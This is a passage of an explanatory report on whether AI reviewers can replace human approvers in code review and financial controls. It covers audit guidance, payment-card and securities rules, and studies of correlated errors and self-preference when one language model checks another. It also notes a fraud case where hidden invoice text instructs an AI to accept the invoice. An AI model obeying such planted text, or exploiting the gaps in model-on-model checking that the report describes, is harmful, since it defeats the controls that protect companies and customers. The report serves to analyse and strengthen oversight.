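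The comparison with 1929 doesn't support requiring a person to approve every item either. The reforms that followed required outside examiners for companies' accounts, but nobody had to approve each entry by hand. Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* similarly argues that an audit examines the system producing the transactions and has never required checking every one. Accounting Today's *Building the architecture before the crash* proposes that accountants issue formal opinions on AI systems. If such opinions existed, the storage company could strengthen its case for doing without a human approver by showing its auditor one on its reviewing model.

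The series' most demanding condition is that auditors have access to what developers keep secret: their training data, their models' weights (the numbers that determine each output) and the reward models that score outputs during training. The writer argues that an auditor without this access would have to disclaim an opinion, which means reporting that the evidence was insufficient to reach one. That may be right for an opinion on a developer's whole system, but the storage company's auditor only has to judge whether this reviewer catches faulty changes well enough, and can investigate that by giving the model faulty changes. Knowing how the developer trained the model would still help the auditor predict how it handles changes unlike those in the test.

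The writer also identifies failures that an outsider could look for this way. One is omission, where a system leaves out something that would have changed the decision. Another is instability, where it reaches different conclusions from equivalent facts. An auditor could test for instability by rewording a pull request's description without changing the code and checking whether the verdict changes.

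Scott Davis (2026) replied to the series as a reader in June, in *'AI cannot audit itself' — a response*. Germer (2026) returned to the theme in October, in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, citing recent failures by large firms to control AI hallucinations (facts or sources that a model invents). Such failures are a good reason to check AI output, but they don't show whether a person must do the checking.

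#### When the models come from different suppliers

Suppose the storage company buys its coding agent from one supplier and its reviewing model from another. The code is no longer self-certified, because the reviewer's supplier had no part in writing it. But that supplier is still certifying its own model, since it trained and evaluated the reviewer and published the results. The company now depends on an unverified claim about the reviewer instead of one about the coding agent. Adding a third model to check the second would raise the same problem. The two models may also make the same mistakes despite their different suppliers, and the storage company still chose both and wrote their instructions.

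A human approver wouldn't meet the series' standard of independence either. She works for the company and may be on the author's team. Auditors can accept her because segregation of duties requires only a second party who can refuse the change, which is less than an auditor's independence.

The self-certification argument still applies when the two models come from different suppliers, but it only supports requiring outside evidence that the AI reviewer works. It doesn't establish that a person must approve each change, even when both models come from the same supplier.

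### What SEC accounting staff have said

Staff from the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, which advises the Commission on accounting and auditing, discussed AI at the accounting profession's annual conference in Washington in December 2025. Anita Doutt, a senior associate chief accountant, emphasised that AI is a tool and not a replacement for human judgement, according to Deloitte's summary, IAS Plus' *Highlights of the 2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference* (2025). On another panel, the Deloitte partner Will Bible said companies should design AI systems "in such a way that the human remains responsible".

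KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) reports that Doutt stressed explainability, meaning that people can find out why a model produced an output, and audit trails that let them validate it. She also said that companies need to monitor AI models continuously because the models change. McGowan (2025), in *Audit Insider*, a newsletter from the Center for Audit Quality, reports that speakers reminded auditors to understand and document a model's design and to maintain human oversight in AI-driven internal controls.

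These remarks count clearly against a company that hands its controls to AI and stops paying attention, but less clearly against an AI reviewer that approves changes under human supervision. None of these accounts describes the staff asking for a person to approve each item. Stout's *AICPA & CIMA 2025 Conference Day One Highlights* reports that a separate panel, on AI in financial reporting, considered human judgement essential for interpreting a model's outputs, designing controls and assessing risk. A company could keep people in all those roles and still let the model approve routine changes.

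Speakers on that panel also treated human review as one option among several. Amie Thuener, Alphabet's corporate controller, listed it beside methods such as testing a model on data with known answers. The accounting firm KPMG expects companies to rely heavily on human review at first, then gradually move towards more automated controls as they grow more confident in the models. This prediction is not SEC policy.

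SEC staff statements have "no legal force or effect", Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl noted in a written statement from the same conference, republished in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). The audit rules don't offer much more guidance on AI. According to IAS Plus, Fariba Nasary, another member of his staff, told the conference that the people who wrote the current standards did not have today's AI in mind.

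The office has since moved towards reminders. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that Deputy Chief Accountant Michal Dusza said in June 2026 that the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance. On 3 December, Hohl published a statement on what he calls "super intelligence" in financial reporting. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives its subtitle as "The Guiding Principles Still Hold". A Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), says Hohl wrote that management remains responsible for accurate financial statements and effective internal control, and cannot transfer that responsibility to technology suppliers. This supports the accountability argument, but it makes management as a whole responsible, not whoever approves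 a particular change.

### Rules that name a person

Some security and financial rules assign tasks to people, but these are mostly tasks other than approval. Companies may still assume that the rules require a human approver.

Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to set access rights that support the separation. "Individuals" suggests people, but each organisation decides which duties to separate, and NIST's accompanying discussion refers to "different individuals or roles". Kosli cites AC-5 for the rule that a reviewer must be a different person from the author. That is a reasonable way to apply the control, although AC-5 doesn't mention code review. NIST's stated concern is abuse of privileges by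 someone acting alone, which is also the risk when one person controls both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it.

PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards. Requirement 6.2.3.1 of version 4.0.1, as reproduced on the website WithPCI, calls for review by "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must also approve the change before release. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, someone with formal responsibility for releases can act as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A single change may therefore involve three people.

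But all of this applies only "if manual code reviews are performed". The guidance to the parent requirement, which WithPCI also reproduces, allows manual reviews, automated reviews or a combination. A company that replaces its human reviewers with an automated process therefore doesn't have to follow the rule about who the reviewers must be. It still needs approval for changes, because requirement 6.5.1 separately calls for "documented change approval by authorized parties". The automated option was probably meant for conventional code scanners, and an assessor might hesitate to treat a language model as one, but the text doesn't exclude it.

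Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify that they have reviewed its periodic reports and that they "are responsible for establishing and maintaining internal controls". An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply can face up to 20 years in prison. The Act makes these officers personally accountable, but it doesn't require them to perform the controls themselves. In the SEC's version of the certificate, they may state that they had the controls "designed under our supervision". Section 404 requires management to assess internal control. It doesn't mention code, although tianpan.co interprets it as forbidding one person to both develop and deploy code.

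Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, which providers must design so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, override its output and stop it. The article requires people to confirm individual outputs for only one kind of system, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match from such a system unless at least two people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

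The EU has postponed Article 14 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says other high-risk deadlines move to 2028. Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover the storage company's reviewer, because AI coding tools generally fall outside Annex III.

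Of these rules, only the one in PCI DSS plainly requires a person to review each software change, and only when the company has chosen manual review.

### Owning the control without approving each change

The main reply to the strict position is that a named person can own the control without approving each item. The storage company could make its head of billing engineering responsible for the AI reviewer. She would decide which changes it may approve, authorise any edits to its instructions, examine its mistakes and suspend it when necessary. If the reviewer let through a bad rounding rule, managers and auditors would know whom to question. KPMG similarly recommends "human owners for end-to-end processes", and the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates work the same way at a higher level.

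This arrangement answers much of the accountability argument. It improves on approval by individual engineers in one respect, because the owner can change the workload, the instructions or the choice of model, while an engineer facing a long queue can only approve or reject. It is less effective against fraud, because someone making dishonest changes does not have to deceive or recruit a second person for each one. It answers the understanding argument only if the owner understands the AI reviewer, which is a different skill from understanding a pull request.

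Ownership becomes a formality when the owner can't evaluate the reviewer. Suppose the storage company gives the job to a compliance manager who doesn't read code. Each month she receives a report on how many changes the model approved and rejected. The numbers look steady, but they would look just as steady if the model were approving every faulty change to the price table. To find out more, she can ask the model or the supplier, whose claims about its own product also need checking. This is the closed loop that the Accounting Today series describes, except that she will take the blame if something goes wrong.

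Dusza raised this problem in June 2026. Ho quotes him asking about suppliers' AI systems, "Does management even have the right handle on what these systems are?" Hohl's later statement makes the question harder to avoid, because a company can't answer it by pointing to the supplier.

Chief executives also certify controls that they couldn't evaluate themselves. They rely on a finance chief, who relies on a controller, who relies on staff who know each process. At every step, someone can judge the work below well enough to notice when it goes wrong. When the storage company replaces its human reviewers, it removes the people at the bottom of that chain who could recognise a bad change to the billing code. An engineer could re-read a sample of the model's approvals instead, but this works poorly if the model is better than the engineer at finding faults, or if both miss the same ones. The owner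 then needs to test the reviewer on changes whose faults she already knows, so that she can judge it without matching its skill.

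## The case for accepting AI review under conditions

The middle position is that an auditor may rely on AI approval if the company can show that the AI review works. An owner who tests her AI reviewer on known faults is already close to this position. The most detailed version of it is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published on 23 February 2026, which applies COSO's 2013 framework to generative AI (models that create new text, images or code) and to agents built on it.

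Because these models are probabilistic and can produce wrong answers that sound certain, COSO wants companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs validation. If a model matches an invoice to a purchase order, the company still has to verify the match. The same applies to an AI reviewer's verdict on a pull request, since that is also a model's output.

The amount of human checking should be "proportionate to the risk being addressed". COSO asks companies to consider how much damage an error could do, how fast the harm would spread and how hard it would be to detect. A spelling correction on the storage company's help page scores low on all three, while the new rounding rule scores high. For areas of significant impact, COSO suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision, which comes close to the strict position.

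COSO also says that generative AI "can help govern GenAI", for example when independent models cross-check each other's output. When a company changes an AI system, COSO wants the release process to include independent validation, which may be "human or automated". But it also wants documented approval of such changes, and says that anyone who can configure an AI system should not also approve its output. In its one example of AI-written code, a human programmer reviews the code. The guidance supports using AI to check AI, but it doesn't discuss whether a model can give final approval to another model's code.

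### Five ways to check an AI's output

COSO lists five approaches, which a company can combine to suit the risks and the purpose of the control.

In human review, a person receives the AI's outputs, ideally with the source documents, and approves, corrects or rejects them. This can mean redoing all of the AI's work or only sampling exceptions, the items the system has flagged. A reviewer who redoes the work can catch any error they would recognise, but one who sees only exceptions can't catch errors the AI made confidently, because the system never flags them. Reviewers can also miss what the AI left out. In one of COSO's cases, an AI recorded expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI failed to record the monthly expense, and someone checking the entries it did make would have found nothing wrong.

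Performance testing gives the AI a set of items with known answers and measures its accuracy. If the company plants errors in the set, it can also measure how many the AI misses. The test can't reveal errors on kinds of items that it leaves out. In another of COSO's cases, a legal team's AI extracted contract clauses accurately from clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. A test that used only clean PDFs would have missed the problem. A test of one version is also weak evidence about later ones. The same team's vendor released an update that made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem and the team reversed the update within 24 hours, but the worse version could have been running for weeks before the check.

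In multi-model validation, a company runs the same item through two models, or through a model and a fixed algorithm, and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one is probably wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Matching results may contain the same mistake, so the second model's independence matters. Even very different models can fail together if they read the same bad data. In a COSO example about marketing, one data feed stopped updating, and the AI kept producing summaries that omitted a competitor's new product. A second model reading that feed would have omitted it too.

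This approach suits invoices better than code, because two models should match an invoice to the same purchase order but will write different programs for the same billing change, and both programs may be correct. AI reviewers like Intercom's judge one finished change, so there is no second answer to compare. The storage company could get closer to COSO's description by having two models write the rounding rule separately, running both versions on last month's usage, and comparing the bills.

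Data analytics monitoring tracks figures about the AI's outputs over time and raises an alert when one leaves its expected range. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* suggests tracking the number and size of transactions and how often people override the AI. This kind of check caught the missing expense when the accounting team compared actual with expected figures at month-end. Monitoring is much worse at catching errors too small to affect the totals, or errors present from the start, which the expected range already includes.

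In third-party validation, an outside assessor examines the model or its outputs and issues a review or certificate. COSO recommends it especially for high-risk uses and for AI bought from a vendor. The assessor can't catch errors that come from something they didn't examine, such as the storage company's own instructions to the model or a version released after the assessment. Ho quotes the SEC's Michal Dusza asking what kind of assurance companies get from service providers about the AI in their products.

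Combining approaches helps because they miss different errors, but some mistakes could get past several of them. Suppose someone at the storage company misreads the customer contract, writes the wrong rounding rule into the instructions for both models, and uses the same rule to work out the expected answers for the performance test. The models would agree, the test would show perfect accuracy and the monitoring figures would stay steady, so only someone who checked the contract would find the error.

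### Where the list comes from

Alphabet's Amie Thuener had presented the same five approaches in the same order at the AICPA conference in December 2025, according to KPMG. In her version of multi-model validation, the second model corroborates the first's results. KPMG reports that her panel agreed that companies need a framework specific to AI, but one that builds on existing principles.

Financial Executives International (FEI, 2026) released such a framework on 25 June. Controllers and chief accounting officers at large public companies wrote it, with input from academics. FEI lists the first four approaches but not third-party validation. It calls the second model a "challenger" and adds a process for resolving outliers. The framework covers AI that a company relies on "as a control" as well as AI that is only part of a process, so FEI evidently thinks AI can be a control.

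FEI would judge an AI system by its results rather than audit its inner workings. As FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* explains, the evidence for a control has traditionally been a person's traceable review and approval, but the logic behind an AI's output may be impossible to inspect, even for the people overseeing it. FEI's approach is nearly the opposite of the one in the Accounting Today series, which called for auditors to see training data and model weights. It is more practical for a company that buys its models, since the vendor is unlikely to hand over either. But it works only if the company knows what the right results are, and good results on ordinary items are weak evidence about unusual ones.

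These three lists shouldn't count as independent endorsements. FEI is one of COSO's five sponsors, and COSO attributes its list to recent discussions among people who work in assurance and risk management. FEI's framework also comes from executives whose companies would benefit from more automation. It is good evidence of what large companies consider reasonable, but not of what their auditors have accepted.

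### When management relies on the AI

COSO asks for more evidence when management relies on AI, meaning that it uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. In COSO's example of reliance, an AI matches each journal entry (an individual record in a company's accounts) to its supporting documents, and management reviews and approves the posting using only the AI's output. In the example without reliance, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review and approval.

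A person approves the entries in both examples, but whether the approval relies on AI depends on what that person looked at. Requiring a human to approve every item therefore doesn't by itself avoid reliance on AI. Likewise, an engineer who approves a pull request after reading only the AI reviewer's summary is relying on the AI. The storage company would then need much the same evidence about the AI reviewer as it would if no engineer had approved the request.

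If the control owner checks the AI's matches herself, an auditor can repeat her checks on the same entries to see whether she was right. Her checks would be just as good if the company had switched models in June. If she relies on the AI instead, its output is the only evidence that a match is right. The auditor then needs to know which model produced the output, under what instructions, and how accurate that combination is. After a switch in June, the auditor would have two systems to evaluate.

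COSO expects a company that relies on AI to meet the usual standard of evidence for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. If the company does not rely on the AI, the expectations may be "proportionately lower".

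COSO's treatment of samples is debatable. When a control owner redoes a sample of the AI's matches, COSO calls this non-reliance. But if she redoes 50 of 2,000 matches and finds no errors, the other 1,950 still depend on the AI. The true error rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean over 100 wrong matches. COSO's definition of reliance also covers any AI output that management uses as "part of the evidence", so a cautious company would keep the fuller records anyway.

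The list of evidence also doesn't include a minimum accuracy, so a company could keep perfect records of an inaccurate reviewer. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) observes that COSO focuses on what a reliable state requires and doesn't prescribe how to achieve it. KPMG adds that companies will still need to validate things like confidence scores, accuracy dashboards and logs, using methods such as performance testing.

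### Approving each item or monitoring the process

*AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), an article from the accounting firm Crowe, compares two ways to keep people involved. In the first, a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it. That review is the primary control, and the AI only assists. The audit evidence, for each item or a sample, is the reviewer's sign-off, a repeat of the work or documented corroboration.

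In the second, called "human-led agents", the automated process runs on its own while people monitor it and step in when an item crosses a threshold or raises an exception. The process is now part of the control, so the company may need IT general controls over it. The evidence also changes, and an auditor would look at exception logs, how the company governs its thresholds, the history of adjustments to the system, and whether people resolved alerts in time.

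Elggren and colleagues recommend item-by-item approval for work that involves a lot of judgement, such as estimates and disclosures, and monitoring for high-volume work with well-defined rules. They rate reconciliations as moderate risk and support for matching and classification as low risk. They write that human-led agents are not yet widely used in financial processes because it is harder to say who owns and governs them.

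They don't discuss code review, which fits neither category neatly. The volume is high, but nobody can write well-defined rules for what makes a change safe. A company could reasonably divide its changes by what they affect, as Vercel does, and monitor styling changes while a person approves each change to billing.

They require less evidence for item-by-item approval than COSO does. They accept a reviewer's sign-off, but if the reviewer looked only at the AI's output, COSO would call that AI reliance and ask for evidence about the AI too.

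Most of the evidence for human-led agents concerns items that the system flagged. Like the compliance manager's monthly figures, it could look normal even if the system accepted every invoice. Elggren and colleagues recommend sampling outputs and tracking accuracy over time. A company that chooses monitoring needs both checks, and the sample has to include items that the system didn't flag.

### An invoice example

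Suppose the storage company receives 5,000 supplier invoices a month. Its control objective is to pay only for what it ordered and received, at the agreed price. One model matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record, and a second model from a different AI vendor checks the match. Conventional software posts the invoice for payment if the second model confirms the match and the amount is below $10,000. All other invoices go to a person in accounts payable.

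In a typical month, the second model disputes 200 matches, and another 150 invoices are for $10,000 or more. The person decides these 350 cases, and the software posts the other 4,650 invoices without any human having read them. At the end of the month, a colleague who can't change either model's settings redoes the matching for a random sample of the 4,650.

| Step | Is it a control? | What it relies on |
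|---|---|---|
| The first model proposes a match | No, this is the work that the later steps check | Complete and legible documents |
| The second model confirms or disputes the match | Yes, because a dispute stops automatic posting | The second model's accuracy, and its not sharing the first model's mistakes |
| The software posts the invoice or sends it to a person | Yes, a conventional automated control | A correct amount, and limits on who can change the rule |
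| A person decides the 350 remaining cases | Yes, a manual control | The person reading the documents and not just the models' explanations |
| A colleague redoes a sample of the 4,650 | Yes, it detects errors after posting | A random sample large enough to reveal a serious error rate |

The last step gives management its only evidence from outside the two models that the 4,650 matches were right. Management still relies on AI for the matches outside the sample, so the company should keep the records that COSO asks for. It may also rely on AI for the other 350 invoices, depending on how the person in accounts payable works.

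COSO gives a similar example in which a single model posts reconciliations automatically when its confidence exceeds a "validated threshold" and no policy exception applies. Anything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then samples the results. Since COSO warns that these models can be wrong even when their confidence is high, the threshold is only useful if the company has shown that matches above it are usually right. The company needs to validate the second model's agreement in the same way.

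The $10,000 limit caps the loss from a single error but not the total loss. If both models misread one large supplier's discount and the company overpays by $500 on each of 400 invoices a month, the loss reaches $2.4 million in a year. The limit also depends partly on the AI reading the amount correctly. If the models read $48,000 on a smudged scan as $4,800, the software treats the invoice as under the limit. A fixed rule that compares the amount with the purchase order would probably catch this, and COSO counts such a rule as a form of multi-model validation.

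Fraud is harder to catch this way. A dishonest supplier could split a $30,000 invoice into four of $7,500, or hide text in an invoice instructing an AI to accept it, and both models would read that text. An employee who can create false purchase orders and delivery records could make a fake invoice match them. The company would need other controls, such as having different people create orders and record deliveries.

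Too many exceptions can also weaken the process. In another COSO example, a wrong currency setting made an AI flag many transactions between companies in the same group, which delayed the monthly accounts by two days. If a similar error raised the storage company's 350 cases to 2,000, the person in accounts payable might start approving them without opening the documents.

### What the guidance leaves open

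COSO's publication is guidance on applying the 2013 framework, as KPMG points out. It is not a new framework or an update to the old one, and it doesn't list every risk or control, although COSO promotes it as closing the gap between AI governance and audit requirements. Deloitte also warns against treating it as a "prescriptive rulebook". So an auditor can't pass or fail a company solely on whether it uses the five approaches.

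The guidance is especially thin on multi-model validation. COSO refers to "independent" models but doesn't define independence, so it's unclear whether two models from the same supplier would count. It also sets no required accuracy for either model or for the pair. Instead, it expects companies to set their own tolerances for things like accuracy and bias, and suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change. That may be realistic, since no reviewer catches everything, but it leaves each auditor to decide whether a company's tolerances are strict enough.

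KPMG adds that when a company fixes a problem with an AI that is part of a control, it should also consider whether the problem was a control deficiency. If the storage company rewrites its AI reviewer's instructions after a billing bug gets through, it also has to ask what else got through under the old instructions.

In October 2026 the AICPA addressed AI more directly by issuing a practice aid, "AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors" (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). In it, the AICPA advises auditors to determine early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, whether directly or through other business functions (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). An AI reviewer of billing code would be an indirect use. But the AICPA has not yet added its more detailed guidance on how to evaluate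 audit evidence when a company uses AI, which is the part most relevant here. Bacudo also mentions AICPA guidance on how a service company's use of AI may affect a SOC 2 engagement.

The PCAOB has no rule specific to AI controls. According to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, PCAOB amendments in effect for 2026 audits cover auditors' use of technology to analyse electronic information but do not address AI specifically. When auditors test a company's controls over such information, the amendments require them to include the relevant IT general controls. The PCAOB is also setting up a process for auditors to consult it on new questions about AI.

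SEC staff said in December 2025 that auditors should consider companies' use of AI when they assess risk, according to EY's *SEC in Focus* (2026). In June, Dusza named COSO's framework and the SEC's guidance for management as useful resources. Hohl also recognised in December that AI can make financial analysis more efficient, 观点新媒体 reports.

Since none of these bodies has set a required accuracy, companies and auditors have to decide it case by case. Deloitte advises management to agree early with its auditors on what would count as sufficient evidence. For the invoice process, that would include how many of the 4,650 automatic postings to recheck each month, and how many errors the company can find before it has to stop relying on the two models.

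## Whether a second model is an independent check

COSO suggests having "independent" models cross-check each other, and "independent" can mean two things. Organisational independence means that the author and reviewer models run under separate accounts, with separate instructions and different owners. Statistical independence means that the reviewer is equally likely to get a change wrong whether or not the author did.

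Segregation of duties provides organisational independence but doesn't guarantee statistical independence. Suppose the storage company runs its coding agent and its reviewing model under separate accounts, and no single person can alter both. An engineer can no longer push through a dishonest change alone. But if both models assume that a partial gigabyte always rounds up, customers still get the wrong bills. Conversely, two models with very different weaknesses give little protection against an engineer who controls both. Billing code needs both kinds of independence, because organisational independence mainly protects against fraud and statistical independence against mistakes.

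### What shared errors cost

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice matches a purchase order. The first model is wrong on a share p₁ of the invoices, and the second model, asked the same question, is wrong on a share p₂. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on p₁p₂ of the invoices. Any excess over that figure is the covariance of their errors. The correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the share on which both fail:

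P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of invoices. If their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both are wrong on 1%. At r = 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, so both are wrong on 5.5%. In a batch of 1,000 invoices, the first model makes 100 mistakes, and the second lets 10 of them through at r = 0 and 55 at r = 0.5. Its miss rate, the share of the first model's mistakes it lets through, rises from 10% to 55%, although it is still right on 90% of all invoices. A company that tells its auditor only that the second model is 90% accurate hasn't said how many of the first model's mistakes it catches.

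The reviewer's accuracy still limits how many mistakes it misses, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the reviewer is. A reviewer that is wrong on 2% of invoices would miss at most 20 of those 100 mistakes, even if all its errors coincided with the author's. Better models could therefore reduce the problem, but by less if models make more similar mistakes as they improve.

### How often models make the same mistakes

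*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their suppliers and designs differed. The 60% leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not a value of r. It still matters for multi-model validation, because comparing answers does not reveal an error when the models give the same wrong answer.

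In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models would agree anyway.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly different models' errors are correlated. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.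 In the invoice example, a correlation of 0.39 would give a miss rate of about 45%, but the correlation may be different for invoices.

*FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most current result and the one closest to accounting. It had models classify 483 passages from annual reports by the kind of transaction they describe. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different suppliers, were equally accurate. Both misclassified 27 of the 43 passages that at least one of them got wrong, so each made 35 errors and shared 77% of them with the other. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share only two or three. The correlation between their errors is about 0.75.

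That number probably overstates the problem for a reviewer. Three accounting experts set the accepted answers and did not always agree, so some of the shared "errors" may be on passages where the right answer is debatable. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and neither was checking the other's work. Still, a company that used one of these models to check the other on this task would have little basis for assuming the check was independent.

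Model-written programs also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then let groups of three programs vote on each output. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when one model had written all three. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size, and a rounding rule mostly concerns edge cases.

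Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 agent-written versions of a missile-defence program on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many versions made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which isn't always the same circle. Voting among three versions still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single version to 131.

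Reviewing code is a different task from writing it, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing review. The study used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed the other 65, compared with about 54 expected from their individual results if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.3, well below the one in the accounting test.

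The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair combined two models, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well. The scoring software also matched findings against descriptions in Korean, while most of Claude's reviews in that run were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. And because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't test whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally, which is what the storage company would want to know.

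### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewing model might also be too lenient towards code that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

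Some of this leniency is correlated error. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge model marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise a related model's output or prefer its style.

More recent tests still find self-preference, though its strength varies by model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports it even when models grade against a list of specific criteria, which was supposed to leave less room for taste. The paper finds the bias on coding problems too, and finds it stronger when the judge recognises its own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o.

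For code, the best evidence against self-preference comes from *Style, Not Self* (2026). Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's about 64% of the time on the same pairs. But when only one of the two solutions had a written description at the top, Claude picked the documented one 84% of the time. Once the researchers put all the code into a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained. DeepSeek even preferred the other model's code in every pairing.

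None of these tests covers the strongest models now on sale, so it is uncertain how much self-preference a company would find in a current reviewer. Even so, a bias toward well-documented code would be a problem for a control, because a wrong rounding rule can be well documented. The storage company could check for this bias by repeating the rewording test for instability and also varying the code's style.

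### Different suppliers and different information

Buying the reviewer from another supplier usually helps, but less than you might expect. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different suppliers. A different product may also not contain a different model. Amazon Q, for example, ran on a version of Claude when Zietsman (2026) used it as a reviewer in *The Specification as Quality Gate*.

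A different kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a verdict or a probability instead of text. The errors of the two kinds were correlated, even with each supplier's more capable versions. The second model also has to be good. In Song's experiment, a cheap reviewer from another supplier scored no higher than the model that had written the material.

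How a company combines the verdicts also matters. A majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority can outvote the one model that flagged the problem. If any single objection sends a change to a person, as in the storage company's invoice process, the company benefits from any differences between the models but also gets more false alarms.

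Financial research has found the same problem as COSO's marketing example, where a second model would have read the same bad data. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search 15,600 annual filings for debt covenants with a numerical threshold, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four received the same extracts and instructions. Gun then had two other models read a sample of the filings in full. Among filings where all four had found no threshold, about 5% contained one, or about 1% under a narrower definition of what counts.

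Gun traced all 16 shared misses in the main sample to something the four models had in common. In five cases, the clause was outside the extracts. In eight, the instructions hadn't asked for that type of clause. In two, the threshold was written as a formula, which the software didn't count. In the last, all four models found the clause, but a rule for checking quotations rejected their answers because the clause ran across a page break.

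An auditor could not have found any of this by comparing the models' answers, because an error they all share produces no disagreement. Gun showed this by changing one shared rule so that loan agreements attached to the filings also counted. The share of filings that each model marked positive rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

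This is another reason to give the reviewing model the customer contract. If the model reads only the coding agent's ticket, and the ticket wrongly says "round up partial gigabytes", the model will confirm the mistake. The contract should come directly from the legal team's files, because a summary by the coding agent would repeat the agent's misreading.

### Kosli's panel of specialists

Another remedy is to give each reviewer a speciality. *Building a Control Framework for the AI SDLC* (Johnston, 2026) describes a panel of 16 reviewer roles built by Kosli, the vendor whose review control maps to CC8.1. The roles cover subjects such as security, architecture and test quality. Each role runs once on Claude and once on Gemini, and a moderator reconciles their disagreements. The panel began reviewing Kosli's production code in April 2026, and most reviews cost one or two dollars.

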